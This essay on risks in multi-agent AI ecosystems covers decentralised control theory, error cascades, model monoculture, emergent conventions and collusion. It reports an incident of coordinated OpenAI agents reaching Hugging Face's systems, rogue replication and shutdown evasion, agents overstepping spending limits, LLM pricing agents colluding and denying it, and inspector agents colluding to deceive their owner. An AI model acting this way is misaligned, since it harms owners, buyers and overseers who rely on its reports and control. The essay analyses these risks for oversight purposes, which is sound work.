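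A company can own every agent in a group and still not notice what the group does. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI was testing separately, coordinated with one another in a July 2026 incident that reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the significance of the agents' communication was "not apparent to the leaders responsible" for its early response. OpenAI didn't need another firm's permission to combine its records, so the obstacles that the cafés face can't explain why it missed the extent of the coordination.

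### Why separate views make planning harder

Local supervisors might still manage without a shared view if someone gave each of them a good rule in advance. Suppose two firms' agents draw power from the same line, which overloads if both firms are busy in the same hour. Each firm is busy half the time, independently of the other, and its supervisor can tell only whether that firm is busy. Pausing a firm's agents for an hour costs £1, and an overload costs £10. The supervisors share the goal of minimising the total cost.

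Someone who could see both firms would pause one of them whenever both were busy. Both are busy in a quarter of all hours, so the pauses would cost an average of 25p an hour. The supervisors can't do this, because neither knows when the other firm is busy. The best they can do is agree that one firm always pauses when it is busy and the other never pauses, which costs 50p an hour. The cost rises to £1 an hour if both firms pause as a precaution whenever they are busy, and to £2.50 if each supervisor leaves the pausing to the other.

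The two supervisors' rules have to be chosen as a pair, because how well one works depends on the other. For example, pausing when busy is right if the other firm never pauses but wasteful if it always does. Each supervisor has four possible rules (pause always, never, only when busy or only when idle), which makes 16 pairs to compare. If the supervisors plan for five hours and each can use all its earlier readings, each has to decide what to do after every one of 62 possible runs of readings, which gives 2⁶² rules each and about 2 × 10³⁷ pairs.

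In 2002, Bernstein, Givan and colleagues proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that better search methods cannot fully remove this difficulty. A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of a system that moves between states. It specifies the available actions, how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, and the reward for each step. A policy specifies what a controller should do after every possible sequence of observations. In the decentralised version, several controllers share one goal. Each has its own observations, and the outcome depends on all their actions.

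| Who controls the system | Difficulty of finding the best policy | What this means |
|---|---|---|
| One controller that sees the full state | P-complete | A computer can find it in a time that grows as a power of the problem's size |
| One controller with a partial view | PSPACE-complete | A computer needs only a moderate amount of memory, but probably a very long time |
| Two or more controllers with separate views | NEXP-complete | No method takes only a power of the problem's size in every case, and the worst cases probably take more than exponential time |

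These results hold even for short plans, with fewer steps than the system has states. The bottom row also holds when the controllers' combined observations would reveal the full state but each controller has only some of that information, as in the power-line example.

A single controller can summarize everything it has observed as one set of probabilities about the present state, and choose the best action for that set without considering how else events might have gone. Two controllers can't plan this way, because the best action for one depends on what the other is doing, which depends on observations the first hasn't seen. A planner therefore has to consider all the possibilities for both at once.

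The proof uses a puzzle about tiling an enormous board with patterned tiles, where only certain patterns may lie next to each other. The system picks two squares at random and tells each controller one of them. Each controller then names a tile for its own square. If both have the same square, they must name the same tile, and if their squares are neighbours, the two tiles must be allowed to lie side by side. Neither controller knows which square the other has, so they can be certain of success only if they have agreed on a valid tiling of the whole board beforehand. The size of a board with a million million squares on each side can be written in a few digits, but finding out whether a valid tiling exists may take a vast amount of work. Bernstein and colleagues showed that a general method for planning decentralised control would also solve every puzzle of this kind.

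### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is about finding the best policy in the worst case. In the power-line example, the best pair of rules took a minute to find. Using those rules cost twice as much as control with a full view, but a fifth as much as doing nothing. Operators of real systems are usually content with a rule that prevents overloads at a tolerable cost, and the theorem doesn't show that such rules are rare.

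Many decentralised systems also have a structure that makes them easier to control. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) sorts these systems by how much the controllers affect one another, and finds that the difficulty ranges from the very hard class above to problems a computer can solve quickly. In the easiest case, no controller's actions change what happens to another or what the other observes, and the total reward is the sum of separate rewards, so the system splits into an independent problem for each controller. An agent that books its owner a haircut is close to this case, while an agent trading in a crowded market is far from it.

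However, finding a policy close to the best is just as hard in the worst case as finding the best one, according to a proof by Rabinovich and colleagues that Goldman and Zilberstein cite. Goldman and Zilberstein also found that letting controllers send messages didn't lower the worst-case difficulty of any class of problem they studied. When sending a message carries a penalty, the planner has to work out when a message is worth sending as well as what to do.

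*Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing* (2023) identifies conditions under which controllers that share information can learn good policies without the enormous computing times of the worst case. It leaves open how to do this in a fully decentralised way without the computation growing exponentially with the number of agents.

Local control is easier in the model than in an open environment, because all the model's controllers have the same goal and a single planner who knows how the whole system works can write their rules before anything starts. The owners of real agents have competing goals and no common planner. The theorem therefore gives no estimate of how badly an AI ecosystem will go, but it is a good reason to doubt that any general recipe for local rules would make an overseer's wider view unnecessary.

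### Reconstructing what happened

A supervisor investigating a failure usually starts with the records. Reid and colleagues call it a *broken attribution chain* when nobody can join the different firms' logs. The firms may use different names for the same transaction, or one may have kept no usable record. The chance of a complete chain falls quickly as more firms are involved. If four in five firms keep records that others can use, a chain through five unrelated firms will be complete only about a third of the time.

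A complete chain may still end at an agent that nobody can tie to an owner. Commercial platforms can issue identities to their own agents, but people who run agents on their own machines have nobody to do this for them, and Reid and colleagues note that a platform has no incentive to identify agents it doesn't control. An agent that has cheated one firm can come back under a new name. One owner can also pose as many, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. This could produce the fifty fake cafés, or a crowd of apparently independent customers who all recommend the same seller. Moltbook showed how easy such identities can be to create, though most of its accounts may have been harmless.

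Good records with known owners are of little use if people can't understand them. Reid and colleagues warn of *legibility collapse*, in which agents that repeatedly deal with one another drift from ordinary language towards shorter or more specialised formats. This can happen without anyone intending it, because formats that save time spread and no party is responsible for keeping the exchanges readable. The loss can be so gradual that an auditor discovers it only when an investigation fails.

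Messages in plain English can become hard to interpret too. In *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) argue that agents' outputs become harder to trace in large networks because the meaning of messages becomes unstable, even when no data are missing. After many rounds of paraphrase, two agents may attach different meanings to the same term, while a person reading the log sees the same word throughout. Bisconti and colleagues propose measuring the share of agents' outputs whose reasons an investigator can't reconstruct from the logs. They had not yet tested their conceptual framework by experiment, so it is unclear how common the problem is.

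An owner can require its own agent to explain each message in plain language. Reid and colleagues recommend this where the agents' working format is unreadable, but they add that the explanation may not match how the agent reached its decision. The owner also can't impose the requirement on other owners' agents. The owner can only refuse to deal with those that don't comply, and will lose business if its competitors are less strict.

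### Agents that outlive their task

Local supervision depends on the owner knowing which of its agents are running. Reid and colleagues describe an extreme failure, which they call rogue replication, in which an agent copies itself, obtains computing power and avoids being shut down. The owner believes it has retired the agent, but copies keep acting, and other people may still hold the owner responsible for them. An owner can also lose track of agents that don't resist shutdown. For example, one agent may start several others to help with a job, and when the owner switches off the first, nobody remembers the rest.

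Simple local measures would deal with much of the ordinary problem. If an owner gives each agent a fixed budget and makes its helpers draw on the same money, a forgotten helper stops when the money runs out. Reid and colleagues recommend such limits on spending, computing power and the number of copies. These limits are weaker against an agent that can earn money or get computing power from someone else. Reid and colleagues also suggest using models too weak to sustain themselves this way, but they admit that deployers are poorly placed to judge how capable a model must be to do so, and they leave that question largely to AI laboratories and safety researchers.

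### Who can call a halt?

Even an owner's correction to its own agent can come too late. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises a purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers. During several days of negotiation, a manager realises the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's system. The agent checked its authority only once, at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. If the exchange had taken place inside one company, the manager could have cancelled it, but here the company has to go through the marketplace's dispute process.

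The powers needed to stop other people's agents are scattered among many parties. A company that sells access to a model can cut off customers who misuse it, but it can't cut off someone who runs a downloaded model at home. A court can order an owner to stop if it knows who the owner is and has authority over them. Nobody can order every platform to shut down, so the platforms would have to agree beforehand on any automatic circuit breakers that work across them.

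Some parties might still cooperate in an emergency without being obliged to. How much that would help depends on the kind of harm. Suppose someone asks 1,000 owners to switch off a faulty agent, and each has a 99% chance of doing so within the hour. On average, ten agents will still be running, and the chance that every owner complies is about 0.004%. If the fault only raises the price of coffee by £1, stopping 99% of the agents ends almost all of the harm. But if the agents can copy themselves, the remaining ten may be enough to replace those that were switched off.

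## How do local errors become failures of the whole?

After 990 owners have switched off their faulty agents, the ten still running may be harmless or may start the trouble again, depending on how many other agents each one affects. Epidemiologists call the average the *reproduction number*, or R. If R is 3, one faulty agent affects 3 others, which affect 9 more, and the tenth round adds about 59,000. If R is 0.9, each round tends to be smaller than the last, and an outbreak that starts with one faulty agent reaches an average of ten agents in total before it dies out.

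A failure that spreads like this is a *cascade*. An error can also hit many agents at once because they rely on the same thing, or grow because agents react to one another's reactions.

### How much protection is enough

Suppose a safeguard makes an agent immune. If a share f of agents has it, only 1 − f of an affected agent's contacts can catch the fault, so R falls from 3 to 3(1 − f). More than two thirds of agents need the safeguard to bring R below 1 and stop the growth. If half have it, R is still 1.5. In the standard epidemic model, where agents meet at random and each can catch the fault once, the outbreak then reaches 58% of the unprotected agents, compared with 94% if no agents are protected. Weaker safeguards need wider adoption. One that blocks 80% of transmissions has to reach 83% of agents, and one that blocks less than two thirds leaves R above 1 even if every agent adopts it.

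Owners who consider only their own losses won't buy enough safeguards to prevent large outbreaks, because each has less reason to buy one as others do. Suppose a large outbreak is certain whenever too few agents are protected to prevent it, and costs each affected owner £100. Once half the agents are protected, an unprotected owner faces an expected loss of £58. If the safeguard costs £58, adoption stops at half, and the outbreak reaches 29% of all agents. If it costs £10, adoption stops at about 65%, just short of the level needed to prevent a large outbreak, and only 3% or 4% of agents are affected. Somebody therefore has to require or pay for an expensive safeguard, and also a cheap one if the harm falls mostly on outsiders.

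Real agents don't meet at random, so some safeguards are much more valuable than others. In the experiments of *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), where agents read one another's work, 43% of the agents affected early on passed the fault to nobody, while the top 20% accounted for 62% of the spread. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated 10,000 agents with a settled convention and added a minority that always promoted a different one. In a network with a few very well-connected agents, the minority had to make up 3% of the population to overturn the convention if its members held the best-connected positions, 16% if they were placed at random and 35% if they held the least-connected positions. Those agents were choosing between words rather than passing on errors, but the lesson for safeguards is similar. Someone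 with a map of the network could protect the few agents that matter most, whereas a local supervisor sees only its own agents' contacts.

### What agents pass on to one another

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested teams of agents built with six common software frameworks by giving the first agent in each team an outdated notice about where some data was kept. In five of the six frameworks, every agent ended up relying on the notice, even in some teams that had a reviewer. In two frameworks where one manager agent dealt with all the workers, a mistake that began with the manager reached everyone, while one that began with a worker reached only 10% to 16% of the team. The notice was part of the first agent's own instructions, which an agent has good reason to trust, so the experiment shows how far an error can spread once an agent accepts it, but not how often agents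 accept errors.

Xie and colleagues also derive a threshold for such networks. An error grows at first if the chance that it passes along a link, multiplied by a measure of how densely the links connect the agents, exceeds the rate at which agents drop it. Links carry corrections as well as errors, so adding agents to a chain can help. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had three different models revise an answer in turn. A score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 after the first model to 0.272 after the third, but accuracy also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769.

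How far local errors spread depends largely on whether anybody checks the work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of organising a team of agents. When agents worked separately and nobody checked their results before combining them, the team amplified errors by a factor of 17.2. When a central coordinator checked the results, the factor was 4.4. Agents with different owners usually have no such coordinator.

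Discussion among agents does not reliably correct errors. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025), agents often gave up correct answers after hearing their peers' reasoning, and debate could lower accuracy even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), two stronger models that started out in a wrong majority corrected themselves in 30% and 34% of cases, and a weaker one did so in 3.6%. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) found that debate can preserve or improve a group's decision while making its members more likely to fail together.

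Agents may also continue harmful work that they would rarely start. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) report in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* that agents did harm in 0% to 5% of ordinary tasks, but in 40% to 95% of cases when they took over work already heading towards a prohibited action. A supervisor who tested such an agent alone would rarely see it do harm. Wu and colleagues propose this as a partial explanation of the mass coordination among OpenAI's agents in July 2026, but they tested only single handovers and did not observe a self-sustaining cascade.

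Shared tools can spread errors even among agents that don't communicate. A tool that returns nothing at least gives the agent a reason to stop, but a wrong figure in the right format gives no such warning. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026), which separates late or missing results from wrong ones, concludes that larger models aren't more tolerant of faults. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) adds that the cause may lie anywhere from the agent to the tool, including the software that connects them, so each company can test its own part and miss the failure. If 300 agents use the same faulty tool, all 300 can go wrong on the same morning without passing anything to one another, so R could be zero.

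### Failures with a common cause

Suppose each of n agents fails on a given day with probability p. The average share that fails is p, however the failures come about. What matters for the whole is how far the share strays from that average. Write 1 for an agent that fails and 0 for one that works. This number has a variance of p(1 − p). Let ρ be the correlation between any two agents' failures. To find the variance of the failing share, add up the n variances and the n(n − 1) covariances, each of which is ρp(1 − p), and divide by n². The result is

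p(1 − p)[1/n + ρ(1 − 1/n)].

The first term in the brackets shrinks as the number of agents grows, but the second hardly changes, just as shared movements stayed in the cafés' average price. The table gives the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) when p is 1%.

| Number of agents | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1% | 3.3% | 4.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 1.0% | 3.2% |
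| 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 1.0% | 3.1% |

If 1,000 agents each fail on 1% of days, independently of one another, about ten fail on a normal day, and the chance of 30 failing on the same day is less than one in a million. A correlation of 0.1 between their failures makes the standard deviation of the daily total ten times as large. A common fault could produce roughly this correlation by stopping all 1,000 agents on one day in 1,000, while about nine fail independently on every other day. Each owner would still see its own agent fail on 1% of days, and could not tell from its own log that the whole system stops about once every three years.

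The shared term is larger than the independent one when ρ exceeds 1/(n − 1). For 1,000 agents this threshold is about 0.001, so even a very weak common cause can matter more than all the separate ones combined.

### How alike are the models?

A *monoculture* exists when many agents rely on the same or similar models and therefore make similar errors. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave open-ended requests to more than 70 language models and measured how close the answers were in meaning. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 71% to 82%. For example, most answers to a request for a metaphor about time compared it to a river.

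These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two unrelated answers to the same request would be. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers with different ideas scored above 0.8, one of the thresholds the original paper used for convergence. The models' answers passed that threshold two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains, and the river still appeared in 80.5% of the responses gathered from newer models. However, nobody had collected human answers for comparison.

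Shared mistakes among AI models are more worrying than shared tastes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured them in over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The study also simulated 20 firms that each picked a model at random and used it to choose the top quarter of applicants to interview. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms' judgements had been independent.

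Other measurements give much higher correlations than the 0.1 in the table. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.68 between the errors of agents using the same model, which makes ten forecasters equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports 0.74 to 0.82 between models from three different companies. Part of that correlation comes from the events, since a real surprise makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. These correlations are also for hard questions, so they shouldn't be used in the formula to represent crashes or bad purchases.

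Monoculture particularly weakens agents' ability to check each other. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* points out that when similar agents share a blind spot, their common failure looks exactly like agreement. Paying for a second, similar agent to review the first therefore buys much less protection than it appears to.

### Reactions that feed on themselves

In April 2011, two booksellers on Amazon used software to set the price of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology textbook. The biologist Michael Eisen worked out that one seller charged 0.9983 times the other's price, while the other charged 1.270589 times the first's. Each rule makes sense alone. The first seller wanted to be slightly cheaper, and the second perhaps planned to buy the book from its rival if an order came in. Together, the rules raised the price by nearly 27% a round. At that rate, a $50 book would take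 55 rounds to reach $23,698,655.93, the price Eisen eventually found.

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, stock indexes that were already down fell another 5% to 6% within minutes, and some shares briefly traded for a cent. Investigators from the two US market regulators found that a large investor's program had set out to sell about $4.1 billion of stock-index futures, contracts whose value follows the stock market. It sold at a pace equal to 9% of recent trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. After the futures exchange's computers paused trading for five seconds, buyers returned and prices largely recovered. Researchers still dispute how much that program contributed to the crash.

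A *circuit breaker* is a rule that automatically pauses activity when some measure passes a set limit. The US had one for the whole stock market, but the 2010 fall was too small to trigger it. Within weeks, regulators introduced five-minute pauses for individual large stocks that moved 10% in five minutes. They later replaced these with price bands, which block trades too far from a stock's recent average price. Under rules in force since 2013, the whole market pauses for 15 minutes if the main index falls 7% in a day, pauses again at 13%, and closes for the rest of the day at 20%. These rules depend on exchanges that can see every price and refuse any trade, and on a regulator that makes them all stop together, since sellers could otherwise go to an exchange that was still open.

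Weak feedback loops settle down without a circuit breaker. Suppose a 1% fall in prices triggers sales that lower prices by another 0.5%, which triggers sales that lower them by another 0.25%, and so on. The total fall is 2%. If each fall is 0.8 times the one before, the total is 5%, and at 0.95 times it is 20%. At 1 or above, prices keep falling until something else stops them, as with the reproduction number R in an epidemic.

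### A model of AI-managed wealth

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates a market in which AI agents manage part of people's savings. Each client's agent forms a view of 20 large US stocks, chooses a portfolio, checks its risk every day and trades immediately. Half of the agents sell when markets become more volatile, and 30% halve their holdings after a loss of 15%. The stocks' underlying returns come from real data for 1990 to 2022, and the agents' trading also moves prices. In the worst 1% of five-day periods, that trading pushed the market down by more than 0.6% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.4% when they managed 5% and 2.2% when they managed 15%. These falls were about 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as those caused by agents with the same views that reviewed their clients monthly, on staggered days.

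Splitting the agents equally among ten providers, instead of having most use one company's model, changed the market-wide fall by only 0.2%, well within the margin of error. The concentrated case used the market shares of consumer chatbots in September 2026, when one provider had 80.5% of use. In that case, the agents' views were about as varied as those of two independent investors, however many clients there were. But an agent that dislikes one stock usually sells it to buy another, so shared opinions move money around inside the market. The whole market falls only if agents sell everything at once, and their similar risk rules made them do so.

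Concentration made a fault at a single provider much more damaging. Misleading information that reached only the dominant provider's agents lowered the market by 1.05%, compared with 0.19% when it reached only the agents of one of ten equal providers. When the information reached every provider, the market fell by about 1.2% or 1.3%, whether there was a dominant provider or ten equal ones. Kohli also concludes that concentration leads agents to crowd into the same individual stocks. The simulations support this less well, since having ten equal providers reduced the crowding measure by only 1% to 5%, about the margin of error.

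Each agent's threshold for selling protects its own client, but the market is in danger when all the agents use the same one. No client's adviser has a reason to notice this. Someone watching ordinary volatility would miss it too, because volatility was 19.5% without agents and 19.7% when they managed 15% of the market. Giving agents different thresholds cut the market-wide fall by 52%, and spreading trades over five days cut it by 24%. Both measures together, plus a limit on the agents' share of trading in busy periods, cut it by 63% at no measurable cost to clients. Adding random noise to the agents' opinions made matters worse.

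Kohli also replayed past crises with agents managing a tenth of the market. The agents deepened the sudden 2020 crash, a fall of about 40%, by 8.6 percentage points. In the slower 2008 crisis, they sold early and bought again before the bottom, which made the bottom slightly higher. All this comes from one researcher's simulation, whose agents follow fixed rules and are not language models. It also leaves out bargain-hunters who might anticipate the agents' selling and either soften the fall or profit from making it worse. The result about risk rules is more convincing than any of the percentages, because it follows from a simple mechanism and persisted under 14 alternative sets of assumptions.

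### When many owners contain a failure

There is a good case that a large, divided ecosystem is safer than all this implies. If one café's agent orders too much coffee, only that café is affected. If a single company ran the agents for all 1,000 cafés, one wrong setting could send too much coffee to all of them.

Agents may also follow the crowd less than people do. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes an experiment by Hansen and Lee that gave language models a test once taken by finance professionals. The models followed their own private information in 61% to 97% of decisions, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. This is evidence against errors spreading because agents copy one another. It gives little reassurance about errors with a common cause, since agents that ignore one another can still make the same mistake.

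Similar behaviour can be useful. Ross, So and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* that more capable models traded more alike. Adding them to a simulated market brought prices closer to the true value when their information was sound. But when every agent read the same false commentary, pricing errors rose to between five and seven times those in a market of random traders.

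An AI ecosystem with many owners contains failures best when errors are mostly separate, each error affects fewer than one further agent on average, and reactions shrink from round to round. When the owners rely on the same model, data or rule, shared causes become the main source of errors. Counting the companies doesn't show whether they share these things. In the simulated markets of *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow* (2026), the same mix of models could trade as a varied group or a uniform one, depending on how the news was worded. How real markets behave is still unclear, because none of the studies reviewed in *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) documents coordination between different firms' agents in a live market.

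Diversity also has a drawback. Suppose each model provider has a fault on 1% of days that disables all its agents. With one provider, everything stops on 1% of days. With ten equal and independent providers, a total stop is practically impossible, but at least one provider has a fault on 9.6% of days. That is a good trade for coffee deliveries, where losing a tenth of the agents is a nuisance and losing all of them is a crisis. It is a bad trade for a *weakest-link danger*, a harm that any one careless or hostile party can cause for everyone. If a fault at any provider could set off a cascade that the others' agents couldn't resist, a cascade could begin on nearly ten times as many days with ten providers as with one.

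## What rules emerge among agents when nobody sets them?

Even agents that share no model, data or fault can end up behaving alike, because each adjusts to the others it deals with. The result may be a *convention*, a practice that people or agents follow mainly because others do, such as driving on the left. If the coffee buyer's agent and the supplier's agent traded often enough, they might settle on writing the month before the day, and the coffee would no longer arrive four months late because of a misread date. Other agents could copy them until most of the ecosystem followed the rule, even though nobody had proposed it.

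### Agreeing on a name

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had language-model agents play a naming game to test whether they form conventions. The software repeatedly picks two agents at random, and each chooses a letter from a list of ten without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they differ. Each agent can see the results of its own last five games, but its instructions don't mention a wider group. In groups of 24, three of the four models tested settled on a single letter within about 15 rounds, and groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

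Some letters won far more often than others, although no letter was better and even when agents showed no preference at the start. In a version with only the letters Q and M, agents using the model Llama 3.1 first chose M 51% of the time, which is consistent with chance. They almost always kept a letter that had just worked and switched after a first failure. The bias appeared after two failures, when an agent that had tried M and then Q went back to M 85% of the time, but one that had tried Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time. Testing a fresh agent would not reveal this preference, because it depends on what happened in the agent's earlier games.

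Once a group had settled on a letter, Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the other one. In a laboratory experiment with people, such a committed minority had to make up about 25% of the group to overturn a convention. Among the language models, the share needed ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had settled on. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the less favoured letter without any committed minority.

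Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected in 2025 that the models may have been trained on text about naming games and simply reproduced the known result. In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), the experimenters accept that this is a real problem for such research but deny that it explains their findings. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran five kinds of social experiment on twelve other models and judged convention formation the only robust result. But the agents had often agreed quickly because they all saw the names in the same order. When each agent got the list in its own order, agreement took one and a half to two and a half times as long in seven of eight models and became unreliable in the eighth. Ashery and colleagues had shuffled their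 lists from the start, so this doesn't undermine their result.

Agents are less likely to settle on a single convention when they don't meet at random. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (2026) examined 17 cases in which agents writing on shared pages could choose between two forms, such as "relay" and "bridge". The agents tended to copy whatever was already on the page, so each page became fairly consistent, but pages differed from one another. Two uses on the same page were 19 percentage points more likely to match than two uses on different pages. An agent that moved between such pages might have to learn a new convention each time.

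### How prices can stay high without an agreement

Unlike a convention about which letter to use, a convention about prices can cost people outside the group money. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues let simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market using *Q-learning*. Each program estimated how much long-run profit each possible price would bring, given the latest prices in the market. It usually charged the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tried another, and updated its estimates from the results. The programs couldn't communicate, yet they learned to keep prices above the competitive level. If one cut its price, the other also charged less for several rounds before prices gradually recovered.

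In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put language-model agents in the same kind of market. Each of two sellers pays 1 per unit for its product. When both charge the competitive price of 1.47, each earns about 22, and neither could earn more in a single round by changing only its own price. If both charge 1.92, the price a monopolist owning both firms would choose, each earns about 34.

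Two sellers can keep prices high without promising each other anything if each expects the other to retaliate against a price cut. A seller whose rival charges the higher price of 1.92 can earn about 41 by charging 1.66, a gain of about 7. But if the cut makes both sellers return to the competitive price in the next round, the seller then loses more than 11. It is therefore better off leaving its price alone if it expects even one round of retaliation.

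Fish and colleagues ran each market for 300 rounds. Every agent received the prices from the last 100 rounds, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and they did not suggest cooperating with its rival or avoiding a price war. Half of the 42 main runs used a prompt that warned against actions that "undermine profitability", and the other half used one noting that lower prices usually increase sales volume. GPT-4 agents charged more than the competitive price with both prompts. They charged substantially more with the first prompt than with the second, which brought total profits close to the monopoly level. In February 2026, GPT-5.2 charged an average price of 1.79 with the first prompt, about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

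To test whether concern about a price war helped keep prices up, Fish and colleagues reset finished runs to an earlier round and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding one. The agent then charged substantially more than it had the first time. A seller could easily miss this tendency, since GPT-4 answered no when Fish and colleagues asked whether it would lead a seller into collusion.

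### When the price convention breaks down

Later experiments show that high prices depend a good deal on the set-up. Garra (2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*. With the first prompt, prices exceeded the competitive level in 76% of runs but rarely reached the monopoly level. With the second, the average price was below the competitive level. Garra therefore replicated the effect of the wording, but not the finding that both prompts lead to high prices.

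In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used another model, DeepSeek-R1, and varied how similar the sellers were. They told "patient" agents to care about future profits and "short-sighted" agents to care only about the present.

| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
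| Two agents, one with less market data | 7% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| Two patient agents, one using a larger model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Adding sellers eventually brought prices down, though prices were higher with three sellers than with two. Mixing large and small models didn't lower prices, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed it. A market could therefore have many different models but very little competition, and a regulator that only counted the models would miss this.

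Some unwritten price rules are good for buyers. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied a market where sellers offer identical products and the cheapest gets every customer. The study paired seven standard learning programs in every combination. Of the 21 markets that excluded one particularly erratic method, 20 ended close to the competitive price, just above cost. Each program pursued only its own profit, and buyers got low prices without a regulator having to work out the right price. But when slow learners competed only with one another, they typically took hundreds of thousands of rounds to approach the competitive price.

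Language models could keep prices high even in that market, depending on how their owners used them. Agents that saw the full history of both sellers' prices and set a new price each round could keep prices well above cost. Agents that received only occasional summaries of past results, and responded with a range of prices to try, drove prices down when they competed with one another. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an auditor needs to know how a firm has set up its agent, as well as which model and prompt it uses.

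There is also some evidence from real markets, though it concerns older software. Keppo and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, who found that pricing algorithms raised profit margins only where all the local competitors used them. Firms started using language models for pricing only recently, so public data on the results are scarce. Language-model agents have kept prices high in simulations, but it is still a conjecture that they do so in live markets.

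### Side deals against the owner

The pricing agents in these experiments serve their owners at the buyers' expense, but agents can also collude in ways that harm their owners. The economist Jean Tirole modelled this problem in 1986 with an owner, a supervisor and a worker. The supervisor sometimes learns that a job was easier than the worker admits, and the owner would pay less for the job if told. The worker can offer the supervisor a share of the extra pay to keep quiet. To prevent this, the owner has to pay the supervisor at least as much to report the truth as the worker would pay to hide it.

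Garicano (2026), in *OpenAI Thought It Was Testing Agents. It Had Founded an Organization*, applies this work to the agents that reached Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. He argues that rewarding each agent correctly isn't enough when agents can make deals with one another. One of his examples is a 1939 study of men who wired telephone equipment and supposedly earned more when they produced more. Management believed this pay scheme was working, but the men had agreed among themselves what counted as a fair day's work, and anyone who worked faster got a punch on the arm.

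A reward can be right for each agent and still fail for a pair. Suppose an owner has two agents inspect every coffee delivery, and half of the deliveries have a fault. The owner can't see the faults, so it gives each agent 10 points whenever their reports agree. A proper inspection always shows whether there is a fault, but it takes computing time, which lowers the agent's score by 2 points. An agent that skips the inspection reports that the coffee is fine. The table shows the average points per delivery, with the first agent's points listed first.

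| | Second agent inspects | Second agent skips |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent inspects** | 8, 8 | 3, 5 |
| **First agent skips** | 5, 3 | 10, 10 |

If both agents inspect, one that skips on its own drops from 8 points to 5, so an owner who checked the incentives one agent at a time would find nothing wrong. But if both skip, their reports always agree and each gets 10 points, while the owner learns nothing about the coffee. This deal doesn't need a bribe, and once it is in place, neither agent can gain by leaving it.

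Economists call a set of rewards *collusion-proof* if no group can do better by making its own deal than by following the rules. Suppose the owner opens some deliveries and gives points for those only if the report is correct. Agents that always skip would be wrong about half of the opened deliveries, so their deal is worse for them than following the rules once the owner opens more than 40% of all deliveries. If the owner also deducts 30 points for each wrong report, opening slightly more than 10% is enough.

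Even then, the agents could take turns inspecting and share the answer. Both reports would be correct, and each agent would average 9 points. But the owner would be rewarding two reports based on a single inspection, so if the inspecting agent made a mistake, the second report would repeat it. The owner would have to prevent this deal too, either by stopping the agents from communicating or by making them lose more points for sharing an answer than they save.

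Garicano considers it virtually certain that agents able to try thousands of approaches in seconds will find any profitable side deal. The pricing experiments don't support a claim that strong. Keppo's five sellers would all have profited from higher prices but failed to sustain them. However, those sellers could communicate only through their prices. Fish and colleagues cite an experiment by the company Andon Labs in which language models had other ways to communicate and used them to collude.

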